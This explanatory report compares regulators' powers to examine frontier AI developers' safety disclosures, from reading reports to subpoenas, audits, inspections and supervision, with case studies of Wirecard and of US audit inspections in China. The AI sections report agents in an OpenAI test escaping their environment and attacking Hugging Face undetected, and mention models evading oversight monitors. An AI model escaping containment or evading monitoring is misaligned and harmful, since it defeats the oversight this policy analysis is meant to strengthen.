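# Regulators' powers to examine the practices behind companies' safety disclosures

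## What a regulator can do with a safety report

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish documents about their models' severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about the steps they take to limit those risks. At first they did so voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union now require some of these disclosures, so officials have safety reports to read, much as securities regulators have annual accounts. To examine what a company does from day to day, officials need separate legal powers. Banking and accounting regulators have long had such powers, which vary considerably in what they allow an official to see.

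### What developers publish

The central safety disclosure is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Other safety disclosures include model reports (or "system cards"), which give the test results and safeguards for a single model, and incident reports, which describe things that went wrong.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that the framework must also cover models used inside the company, including the risk that such a model evades the mechanisms meant to oversee it. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within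 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act provides for similar quarterly summaries, which stay confidential. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that describe how the company uses the model, including to develop other models. However, Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information developers must disclose about internal use.

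### Why a report cannot prove its own claims

Suppose a developer's report contains the sentence "automated monitoring reviews 99% of our internal AI agents' actions". An agent is an AI model that runs code and uses other software to carry out long tasks with little human help. The monitor would typically be another program that reads a log of the agent's actions and flags the suspicious ones. The sentence is invented but realistic. OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Charnock and colleagues would like developers to disclose a similar figure, the proportion of changes to their training pipelines that a human expert reviews.

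A reader cannot tell from the sentence which agents the company counted, whether it included test runs, or what it means by an "action". If the agents take a million actions a day, 10,000 go unreviewed, and these could be scattered at random or be every action from one unmonitored cluster of machines. The figure also does not show what happens after the monitor flags something.

These gaps have mattered in practice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, its monitoring failed to alert the researchers in charge, and the company learned of the breach about a week late (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). A monitoring tool had raised an alarm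 on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company could truthfully report a very high rate of monitoring and still have failures like these if its count excluded test runs or if "reviewed" included alarms that staff saw but did not act on.

Charnock and colleagues concede that, under their own proposal, an outsider without access to the internal models and the infrastructure around them can hardly confirm a report, and a developer could understate its risks. They still think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published framework is a written record that regulators can return to if a safety claim later proves false or incomplete. This is a fair argument about plain falsehoods that eventually come to light, but it is weaker for a figure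 that is true under a generous definition, because that figure may never be found to be false.

Longer reports would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. A full description of a monitoring system, for instance, would help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including the models themselves. Outsiders also seldom learn the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Mandatory publication could even make matters worse, because a company that must publish what it finds has a reason to look less closely.

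### Reading, asking and compelling

An official whose only power is to read can still compare the 99% claim with the last quarterly summary, the company's framework and what other developers report. A contradiction between any two of these would be informative, but the comparison would not reveal a false figure that the company repeats consistently.

The regulator's next power is the information request, a written demand for answers or documents that is binding if the law punishes refusal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. A request about the monitoring claim would get the company to state which agents the number covers, over what period, whether it includes test runs, and who calculated it. The answers would still be the company's own account of itself, but they would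 be more exact and so easier to prove wrong later.

A regulator needs to compel documents and testimony to get records that the company did not write for it. It usually does this with an investigative subpoena, a legal order it issues to find out whether someone broke the law. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent such subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, and an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* expects it to also seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

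With a subpoena, officials could obtain the spreadsheet behind the 99%, the log of alarms, and perhaps a message in which an engineer complains that the figure leaves out half the agents. They could also require that engineer to answer questions. But they can obtain only records that exist, and mostly those they know to ask for. If nobody at the company ever checked the monitor against the full set of agents, there is no document to hand over. Officials also need a possible breach of law to investigate. The FTC's concern is harm to consumers, and a monitoring system can be poor without anyone having deceived or injured a consumer.

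### What an audit is

In discussions of AI, "audit" can mean anything from an afternoon of test questions to months inside a company. Accountants use the word more strictly, as they do the wider term "assurance engagement". APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian accounting text, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion. The conclusion is meant to give users other than the responsible party more confidence in information produced by measuring or evaluating a subject against criteria.

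From here on, "audit" means a review with four features, which follow from this definition and from common practice. The criteria are fixed before the work begins. The auditor and the company agree on the scope. The company usually selects and pays the auditor. The work ends in an opinion on whether the company's statements or conduct meet the criteria. When a law requires an audit, it typically leaves the company to hire the auditor, and the official receives the opinion or a summary of it.

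An audit of the monitoring claim would be a real advance on anything so far. The auditor would take the company's definition of an agent action, draw a large enough sample from the logs to test the figure, and give an opinion on whether the monitor had reviewed 99% of such actions during the period. But if the definition leaves out test runs, the auditor can correctly give a favourable opinion even though agents in the test environment are not monitored.

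The review that followed the Hugging Face attack shows how much a review's findings can depend on its scope. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reports. They obtained about 1,300 agent transcripts and published 91 pages. Their work was an investigation rather than an audit against criteria, and it appears to have been serious. But the agreed dates excluded the alarm of 27 June, arguably the most revealing fact about OpenAI's monitoring, and the public learned of it from OpenAI's own report.

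Audits do not have to be shallow. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception at the highest. They would also let auditors choose their own metrics and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which goes somewhat beyond the strict definition above. But they say the two upper levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also warn of an "expectations gap" familiar from financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean opinion excludes fraud, but the auditors have accepted a much more modest task.

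### Powers that go beyond an audit

Powers that go beyond an audit therefore differ from it more in control than in depth. The authority, rather than the company, chooses the question, the examiner and the evidence, so the company cannot keep an awkward matter out of the terms of reference. A careful audit may still uncover more than a hurried official visit.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide any such examination into three tasks that different people can do: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In cybersecurity at US nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the evidence but share the work of collecting it with the companies' own staff. Comparing nine regulated fields, they found that public bodies tend to take on more of the work where the risks are grave, the information is sensitive and a few large firms dominate the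 market. The study did not measure whether these arrangements succeed, so it is better evidence of current practice than of what governments should do.

A commissioned review is an examination by an outside expert whom the regulator appoints or approves, usually at the company's expense. The expert may come from the same firms that carry out audits, but has different instructions and a different party to please. Stein and colleagues expect a reviewer chosen by the company to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again, and one chosen by a public body to compete on quality. They add that many publicly appointed reviewers also have conflicts of interest, such as consulting work. With a commissioned review, the regulator could set aside the 99% and ask whether the monitoring catches dangerous actions early enough for someone to stop them.

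In an inspection, officials or people acting for them directly examine premises, records and systems, and question staff. An inspector could pick a group of machines that the company had not prepared for the visit, trace an agent's actions from the raw log to the monitor, and ask whoever was on call the previous night how they handled the alarms. Inspection is the most promising way to find agents missing from the company's own inventory, since no sample drawn from that inventory can reveal them. Outside evaluators with employee-like access can do much of the same work, but only if the company agrees.

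Testing the model differs from the other powers because it examines the product rather than the organisation. Model access can mean ordinary queries or extend to the source code and the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Testers might find that a model is good at disguising a harmful action as a harmless one and, if they also had the monitor, that the monitor misses it. They would learn almost nothing about the share of actions that the company reviews. Testing the weights is highly intrusive, yet it would be less useful for checking this claim than a morning spent reading the logs, so the order of powers is only a rough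 one.

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who may ask for information at any time, even if they don't suspect a breach. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces the approach to banking and identifies two elements: wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels. Their responses can range from informal advice to delaying a product. A supervisor would see whether the 99% figure held up from month to month or fell in the weeks before a launch, when staff were busiest, and could insist on a repair without first proving an offence. Wills acknowledges that supervisors can grow deferential to the industry, especially one that pays far better than the state, or use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they hold make them a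 target for hackers.

Researchers disagree about how much of this work governments should do themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors under public oversight, both because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. Stein and colleagues would also leave many governance and security audits to private firms, but want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive model tests. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

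### Five questions about any such power

Statutes often use the same word, "audit" or "inspect", for quite different arrangements. Five questions help tell them apart, whether the company is a bank or an AI developer.

1. **Who may demand the examination?** It may be a specialist regulator, a state attorney general or a court. In some arrangements only the company itself can set an examination in motion.
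2. **What triggers the demand?** A subpoena generally needs a possible breach of law and an audit may fall due every year, whereas a supervisor needs no occasion at all.
3. **What does it reach?** The answer could be published statements, existing records, staff, running systems or model weights. It also matters whether the power extends to subsidiaries, contractors and papers held abroad.
4. **What does refusal cost?** A fine that is small beside the company's revenue may be worth paying. The loss of a licence or of access to a market is another matter.
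5. **Who sees the result?** Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and redacted versions to everyone else. Confidentiality tends to make companies more forthcoming with the examiner, but it also means that the public may go on reading "99%" long after an official has learned what the figure leaves out.

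## Wirecard: a German regulator that could not look behind the accounts

Wirecard was a German payments company whose shares joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, in September 2018. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. Two bodies shared the job of checking its published accounts. The first could not compel anyone to answer its questions, and the second, which had that power, took over only after the company had collapsed.

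### The two stages

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association founded in 2005, handled the first stage. According to *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a study of the case by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), FREP depended on the company's consent at every step. It could question the company's legal representatives and anyone else the company named, but it could visit the premises or talk to the auditor only if the company agreed. FREP saw this as a strength because it believed companies would speak more openly to experienced accountants who had no power to punish them. In 15 years, companies refused to cooperate in only 33 of its 1,537 examinations.

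BaFin, the federal financial regulator, ran the second stage. If a company accepted that its accounts contained an error, BaFin merely made it publish the correction. BaFin could conduct an examination of its own in four situations:

- the company refused to cooperate with FREP;
- the company rejected FREP's finding of an error;
- BaFin had substantial doubts about the accuracy of FREP's result or the proper conduct of its examination;
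- the company was a bank, an insurer or an investment company, and BaFin was already carrying out a special examination of the same subject.

If BaFin had specific indications of a material breach of accounting rules, it could also request a FREP examination and set its scope. But FREP still carried out the examination, and the company could decline to take part.

Once BaFin took over, section 107 of the Securities Trading Act gave it much stronger powers. It could demand information and documents from the company, its management and supervisory boards, its staff, its auditors, and the employees and auditors of its subsidiaries. It could also inspect the company's premises without consent.

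The arrangement rewarded cooperation. It let honest companies settle debatable accounting policies among accountants, but a dishonest company could also avoid BaFin's involvement by answering FREP's letters. The low number of refusals is consistent with companies cooperating for either reason.

### From the first allegations to insolvency

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. Outside Europe it lacked the necessary licences, so it worked through partner companies in places such as Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. It booked the fees merchants paid these partners as its own revenue. It also said that trustees held large sums in escrow accounts as security against the partners' losses. An examiner needed evidence from outside Wirecard to find out whether the customers, payments and escrow money were real.

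The *Financial Times* began to question Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. FREP had already picked the 2014 accounts for a routine examination. During the examination, BaFin forwarded FREP a magazine article about a report in which Zatarra Research and Investigations accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. A whistle-blower also wrote to FREP about odd balances in the payments business and offered to talk, but FREP believed that its confidentiality rules did not allow this. In December 2016, after more than 19 months, FREP closed the examination without finding an error. ESMA concluded that FREP had spent its time on minor items and had not been sceptical enough about the allegations. Neither FREP nor BaFin selected Wirecard for another examination in the next two years.

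On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on forged and backdated contracts at Wirecard's Singapore business. On 15 February BaFin asked FREP to examine the 2018 half-year accounts, with a scope limited to the new allegations. BaFin also suspected an attack by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. It banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months and in April filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists for suspected market manipulation. FREP later gave the complaint as one of its reasons for doubting the articles, although the complaint did not concern whether they were true.

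In March and April the newspaper reported that three partner companies had accounted for over half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all of its profit in 2016. Reporters who went looking for partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines found that the offices were tiny or did not exist. The €1.9 billion later turned out to be missing from this part of the business. FREP read the articles but did not discuss them internally. BaFin told ESMA that neither its accounting team nor its market-abuse team had known of the articles.

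The examination moved slowly. FREP normally put five people on a case, of whom two did most of the work, and each examiner was typically involved in six or seven cases. It sent Wirecard a first set of questions on 1 April 2019 and a second on 18 June, then changed the examination team, as planned. The third set followed on 22 May 2020, eleven months after the second. In its first letter, FREP had asked for permission to speak to EY, Wirecard's auditor. It got no formal answer and did not ask again for over a year. When Wirecard proposed a meeting with its management in January 2020, FREP did not arrange one.

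Part of the delay was deliberate. In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented customers, and the company's boards hired the accounting firm KPMG to conduct a special audit. FREP and BaFin widened their examination to the partner business, but FREP decided to wait for KPMG's results. ESMA accepted that waiting could be efficient. KPMG's audit reportedly took 40 people six months and cost €10 million, whereas FREP's budget for special examinations in 2018 was €400,000. But FREP did not see KPMG's engagement letter until late January 2020, so for three months it relied on an audit commissioned by the company under suspicion without knowing the audit's scope.

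KPMG delivered its report on 27 April 2020. It had traced €85 million in payments from two partners into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, but it could not verify an escrow balance of about €1 billion because Wirecard did not produce the trustees' bank statements. Wirecard nonetheless told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. Before the report came out, Wirecard had also made reassuring announcements about KPMG's interim results. BaFin considered those announcements misleading and filed a criminal complaint against the company on 2 June.

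The decisive evidence came from the banks that supposedly held €1.9 billion for Wirecard. On 16 June EY told Wirecard that, according to these banks, the confirmations for the money were forgeries. EY also told BaFin, which notified the public prosecutor on 18 June. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June. In July FREP concluded that the 2018 accounts were wrong. Wirecard answered that it was in no position to comment, and FREP treated this as a rejection of its findings, which met one of the conditions for BaFin to take over the examination. BaFin opened its own examination on 24 July, a month after the insolvency filing.

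### Missing powers or unused ones

BaFin argued that it could not have uncovered the fraud with the powers it had. Even if it had taken over the accounting examination, it could not have made banks disclose account information. It had wider powers to investigate market abuse, but it believed the special rules on accounting examinations prevented it from using them. A legal opinion by Professor Uwe H. Schneider supported that reading.

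FREP replied that BaFin could have taken over much earlier, relying on the "substantial doubts" condition in section 108 of the Act. FREP could talk only to management and the people management named. It argued that it therefore could not conduct a proper examination if management itself was under suspicion, and that BaFin knew this. A working group of German professors of accounting and auditing law made the same argument in July 2020. BaFin disagreed. It argued that the legislature had created the two-stage system after earlier accounting scandals, so an allegation of manipulation could hardly be a reason to take a case away from FREP. The two bodies had met to discuss fraud in October 2015, and five years later they still gave different accounts of what they had agreed.

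ESMA thought that BaFin and FREP should both have extended the examination to the partner business in the first half of 2019. But it also found that they may have lacked the powers to gather enough evidence of a crime to bring to the prosecutor. It concluded that BaFin could not properly judge FREP's work because it had requested and received too little information. ESMA acknowledged that its reviewers could not entirely set aside what they knew about the outcome.

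Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, called the analytical framework of ESMA's review narrow. The investor group BETTER FINANCE (2020) complained that ESMA had not looked into BaFin's handling of the *Financial Times*'s warnings. That complaint is only partly fair, since ESMA did examine how BaFin's accounting staff had missed the articles. But ESMA reviewed only the supervision of financial reporting and did not assess BaFin's decision to pursue the journalists.

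BaFin was right about the banks, because the text of section 107 did not cover trustees, banks or business partners, and it was evidence from banks that ended the fraud. But the section did cover EY, Wirecard's auditor. After taking over the examination, BaFin could have asked EY how it had confirmed the escrow balances, and asked Wirecard for the statements that KPMG later failed to get. If Wirecard could not produce a bank statement for €1 billion, BaFin could have noticed that without forensic powers. Wirecard might, however, have responded with forgeries, as it did with EY.

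It is harder to say whether BaFin could have taken over in time. "Proper conduct" most naturally refers to the way FREP ran its procedure. In the spring of 2019 FREP was sending questions and Wirecard was answering them, so BaFin had a reasonable case for staying out. That case was much weaker by May 2020, because the examination was 15 months old, KPMG had been unable to verify the money, and FREP had not yet sent its detailed questions about the partner business. BaFin reviewed FREP's progress twice that month and concluded each time that it had no substantial doubts.

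BaFin also had options that did not require taking over the examination. It could have formally ordered FREP to widen the examination when the articles about the partners appeared. It could also have gone to the public prosecutor, who had full forensic powers, and it was obliged to do so if an examination gave rise to a suspicion of crime. Both BaFin and FREP considered the threshold for this to be high, and ESMA did not assess whether they were legally correct. Under the separate rules on market manipulation, BaFin filed its complaint against the journalists almost 14 months before its first complaint against Wirecard. The law did leave a gap in BaFin's powers, but BaFin never reached the point where the gap would have limited it.

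### What the 2021 reform changed

Germany responded with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG), which took effect in July 2021. The two-stage system ceased at the end of that year.

| | Until the end of 2021 | Since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | FREP, unless BaFin could take over | BaFin alone |
| Company's consent | FREP needed it | BaFin does not need it |
| Who must supply information | After a takeover: the company, its boards, staff, auditors and subsidiaries | Also third parties, such as banks and business partners |
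| Questioning | BaFin could require information from people connected with the company | BaFin can also summon people and question them formally |
| Searches | BaFin had no such power in accounting cases | BaFin can search premises and seize evidence, as a rule with a court order |
| Publication | BaFin disclosed errors, but had never announced an examination before Wirecard's | BaFin can name the company when it orders an examination |

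ESMA had recommended giving BaFin or FREP access to BaFin's general investigative powers, assuming the two-stage system would remain. The German parliament went further and abolished the first stage. That probably matters as much as the new power over third parties, since BaFin no longer has to decide whether FREP's work is bad enough to justify stepping in. It can order an examination when it has concrete signs of a breach or as part of a random sample, and it can enforce its demands with coercive fines. The reform also restricted private share trading by BaFin's staff. ESMA had found that members of the market-abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities, though nobody in the accounting team had.

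The new powers would have been of limited help with Wirecard's escrow accounts. BaFin can now question a bank in Frankfurt directly, but a trustee in Manila does not have to obey a German order. BaFin still needs foreign authorities' help to get evidence held abroad, and US inspectors of audit firms faced the same difficulty in China.

### The new powers in use

BaFin's accounting checks covered 447 companies in July 2024, according to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024*. BaFin completed 46 examinations that year and found errors in 10 of them. It dropped another five because they were no longer in the public interest, for example where a company had left the stock exchange. The errors mostly concerned the notes to the accounts and the management report, including how companies described their business, risks and forecasts. Others involved asset values, revenue recognition and cash-flow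 statements.

BaFin examines fewer companies than FREP did. FREP carried out 80 to 100 full examinations a year when about 550 companies fell under the system, or roughly one company in six. BaFin now examines about one in ten. These counts do not show how thorough the examinations were, and BaFin may be doing fewer because it does more work on each.

BaFin finds errors far more often when it acts on a specific suspicion than when it selects companies at random. Over 2023 and 2024, it found errors in 11 of the 15 examinations it had begun on suspicion and 14 of the 73 in its random sample. Tips and press reports therefore seem worth following up. In 2024 BaFin pursued 46 leads from inside and outside the authority, looked closely at 37, and ordered four examinations. It announced all four publicly, so investors knew of the suspicion before BaFin had reached a finding. Companies seldom mount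 a legal challenge. In 2024 BaFin received one new formal objection in this field and faced no new lawsuits.

There is much less evidence about the more forceful powers. BaFin carried out 11 searches in 2024, but these were part of its work against unlicensed financial businesses. It reports no searches in accounting cases and gives no figures for how often it summoned witnesses or demanded documents from a company's banks.

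## US inspections of company auditors and the dispute over access in China

In Germany, BaFin could question Wirecard's auditor only after taking over the examination of the company. In the United States, a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects auditors whether or not anyone suspects their clients. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Its inspectors have strong powers over audit firms, but for more than a decade they could not fully use them in China. That changed only after Congress threatened to bar Chinese companies from US stock markets.

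### Who checks a US company's accounts

A company with publicly traded shares files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The company hires an accounting firm to audit its annual accounts and give an opinion on them. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.

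SEC staff then review some of the filings, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to review every reporting company at least once every three years. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), a review may cover the whole filing, only the financial statements and related text, or a single issue. If something looks wrong or unclear, the staff can send a comment letter asking the company to explain, expand or correct its disclosure. The company replies in writing, and the SEC publishes the letters no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. A company normally has to resolve the staff's comments before it can sell new shares, which gives a company planning a sale a strong reason to answer well. But the staff work from the company's own documents and explanations, and the SEC warns that a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete or accurate.

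Just under 300 employees do this work for more than 7,400 companies. They completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). The inspector general, the SEC's internal watchdog, found that the staff had met the three-year requirement, but that it was often unclear why they had chosen a company for an extra review or how they had decided what to look at. They had recorded the scope in only about 40% of the 43 annual-report reviews sampled. The programme had also recently lost about a tenth of its staff.

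If the SEC's enforcement staff suspect a violation, they can subpoena the company and anyone else with relevant evidence. PCAOB inspectors don't need to suspect a violation, but they examine the auditor's work rather than the company itself.

### How a PCAOB inspection works

Every year, the board inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Federal law also allows the board to conduct special inspections at the SEC's request or on its own initiative.

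PCAOB inspectors decide which audits to review, and the firm has no opportunity to limit or influence the choice under the board's 2026 inspection procedures. The inspectors pick some audits at random, but a board member interviewed in NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member* said the selection is based mainly on risk. Within each audit, they concentrate on the areas that are most complex or most likely to contain a serious misstatement.

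They then read the working papers, in which the auditors record their tests, their evidence and how they reached their conclusions. They also interview the people who did the work. If a company reports $50 million in sales of a new product, for example, the inspectors would check whether the auditor had compared enough of those sales with contracts and payments to justify its opinion. If they think the evidence fell short, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more papers. If they are still not satisfied, they describe the problem in a written comment form, which the firm can answer before the board decides what to include in its report.

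A second part of the inspection covers how the firm is run. The inspectors may interview its leaders and read partners' personnel files to find out, for example, whether the firm rewards partners for careful audits or for winning business. They also look at how it decides whether to take on risky clients and how it follows up on its internal inspections.

The report sorts the findings into four parts:

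- **Part I.A** covers audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The board publishes these findings but identifies the client only by a letter and, usually, its industry.
- **Part I.B** covers other breaches of auditing standards or rules, which are also public.
- **Part I.C** covers apparent breaches of the rules on auditors' independence, again public.
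- **Part II** contains criticisms of the firm's quality control. These stay confidential if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

An investor can therefore learn that a firm signed an opinion without enough evidence, but not which company's accounts the opinion covered. The threat of publishing Part II gives firms a reason to fix their weaknesses, and the board does carry it out. The PCAOB recently announced expanded versions of two earlier reports because the firms had not fixed their quality-control problems in time. But the public never hears about a serious weakness if the firm fixes it within the year.

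The board can also open a formal investigation. If a firm refuses to testify or hand over documents, the board can suspend or revoke its registration, and without registration the firm cannot audit US public companies. The U.S. Code also sets fines of up to $15 million for a firm that commits intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violations. But the board can only request documents and testimony from the firm's clients, and has to ask the SEC for a subpoena if they refuse.

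Inspectors are even more restricted. They see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. If a company forged its bank confirmations, as Wirecard did, inspectors might notice that the auditor had failed to get them directly from the bank, but they could not ask the bank themselves. Inspections assess the auditor's work, so they can miss a company that deceived a diligent auditor. A state might similarly review the private verifiers it licenses to assess AI developers.

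### What the inspections have found

Inspection results have improved quickly at the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In the 2025 inspections, 8% of the audits reviewed at these firms had Part I.A deficiencies, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The 2025 rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. It was much higher at the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%).

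The rates are based on fairly small numbers of audits. KPMG's comes from eight deficient audits out of 64, according to its PCAOB inspection report (2026). EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three in a single year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The large firms are also not typical of the firms the PCAOB inspects, whose overall rate was 39% in 2024. The rate for audits of brokerage firms, which the board reports on separately, was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

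The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether such a rapid fall is credible, since one would expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero. The firms may have improved their audits in response to years of criticism, but inspectors may also have picked easier audits or become more lenient. The published rates do not show why the rate fell. Inspectors still faulted a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they have not stopped finding problems. But the board came under new leadership in mid-2025, which is a reason to look more closely at that year's figures, though not evidence that anyone relaxed the standard.

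A deficient audit also does not mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because companies restate only errors that somebody has found, and PCAOB inspectors cannot search a company's books for them.

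### Refused access in China

Many Chinese companies, Alibaba among them, sell shares in the United States and use auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The U.S. Code requires foreign firms that do such audit work to produce their working papers when the SEC or the PCAOB asks for them. US courts can enforce the request, and a wilful refusal violates the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Chinese authorities stopped the firms from complying fully, citing state-secrets laws among other reasons (DLA Piper, 2022). An accounting firm in Beijing could not give US officials all the papers they wanted without defying its own government. The law let US officials accept the papers through a foreign regulator, but years of negotiations over cooperation failed. In a report quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021), the PCAOB complained that the Chinese side persistently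 took positions that prevented the two sides from completing agreements or carrying them out. The board could have punished the auditors, but that would not have produced the papers.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting or investigating audit firms. The SEC then identifies the companies that use those firms, and these companies must submit documents showing that the foreign government does not own or control them. Foreign companies must also disclose how much of their stock the government holds and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards. If a company used such a firm for three years in a row, the original Act required the SEC to ban trading in its shares on exchanges and over the counter. The company could end the ban by hiring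 an auditor that the PCAOB had inspected. If it then had another year without inspection, a second ban would last at least five years.

The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. They covered 35 firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. When it announced the decision, the PCAOB reported that 15 firms based in the two jurisdictions had signed audit reports for 191 public companies with a combined value of about $1.9 trillion in the 13 months to September 2021.

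### The 2022 agreement and the first inspections

In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. A fact sheet from the PCAOB (2022) lists the board's three conditions for complete access. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep what they needed. The staff could also interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

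The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another of its audits. According to the PCAOB, the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. But they remained closely involved. The securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear, and Chinese officials handled the transfer of documents.

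On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its earlier determinations. Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported in *US PCAOB says is able to inspect firms in China* that this removed the risk of around 200 Chinese companies losing their US listings.

The inspectors' preliminary findings included numerous possible deficiencies, which the board described as normal for a first inspection. Later deficiency rates appear to be very high. Amuse on X's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, a partisan newsletter that accuses the board of doing too little about China, counts seven inspection reports on Chinese or China-related firms over three years, with deficiency rates between 67% and 100% and four firms at 100%. Even if the count is right, these figures need some caution, because the first two inspections covered eight audits between them and the inspectors had sought out difficult ones. Still, such rates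 would be far above those of the large US firms, and without access nobody outside China could have known about the problems.

### Why the trading ban succeeded

The accountants ordered to produce papers could not do so without their government's permission. The trading ban gave the government a reason to grant that permission, because it threatened the companies that hired the accountants. Chinese companies on the three largest US exchanges were worth $1.4 trillion in March 2022, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Gains*. The United States needed Chinese cooperation to get documents from an office in Beijing, but it could impose the ban alone. Because the Act made the ban mandatory, Chinese officials could not hope to persuade the SEC not to impose it.

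In a statement from the PCAOB (2022), Erica Williams, then the board's chair, credited the Act with the breakthrough. She had some interest in praising a law that had given the board more leverage, but the timing supports her claim. After more than a decade of deadlock, the two sides reached an agreement 20 months after the Act passed, before the SEC had banned any company under it. Two weeks after the board announced that it had access, Congress cut the period before a ban from three years to two. The board can make a new determination at any time if China obstructs it again.

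This kind of pressure has limits. A ban would have hurt American shareholders as well as Chinese companies, so a government with discretion might have hesitated to use it. It also works only on companies that want to stay in the market, since a company willing to give up its US listing could have kept its auditor's papers from inspectors.

### The board since 2025

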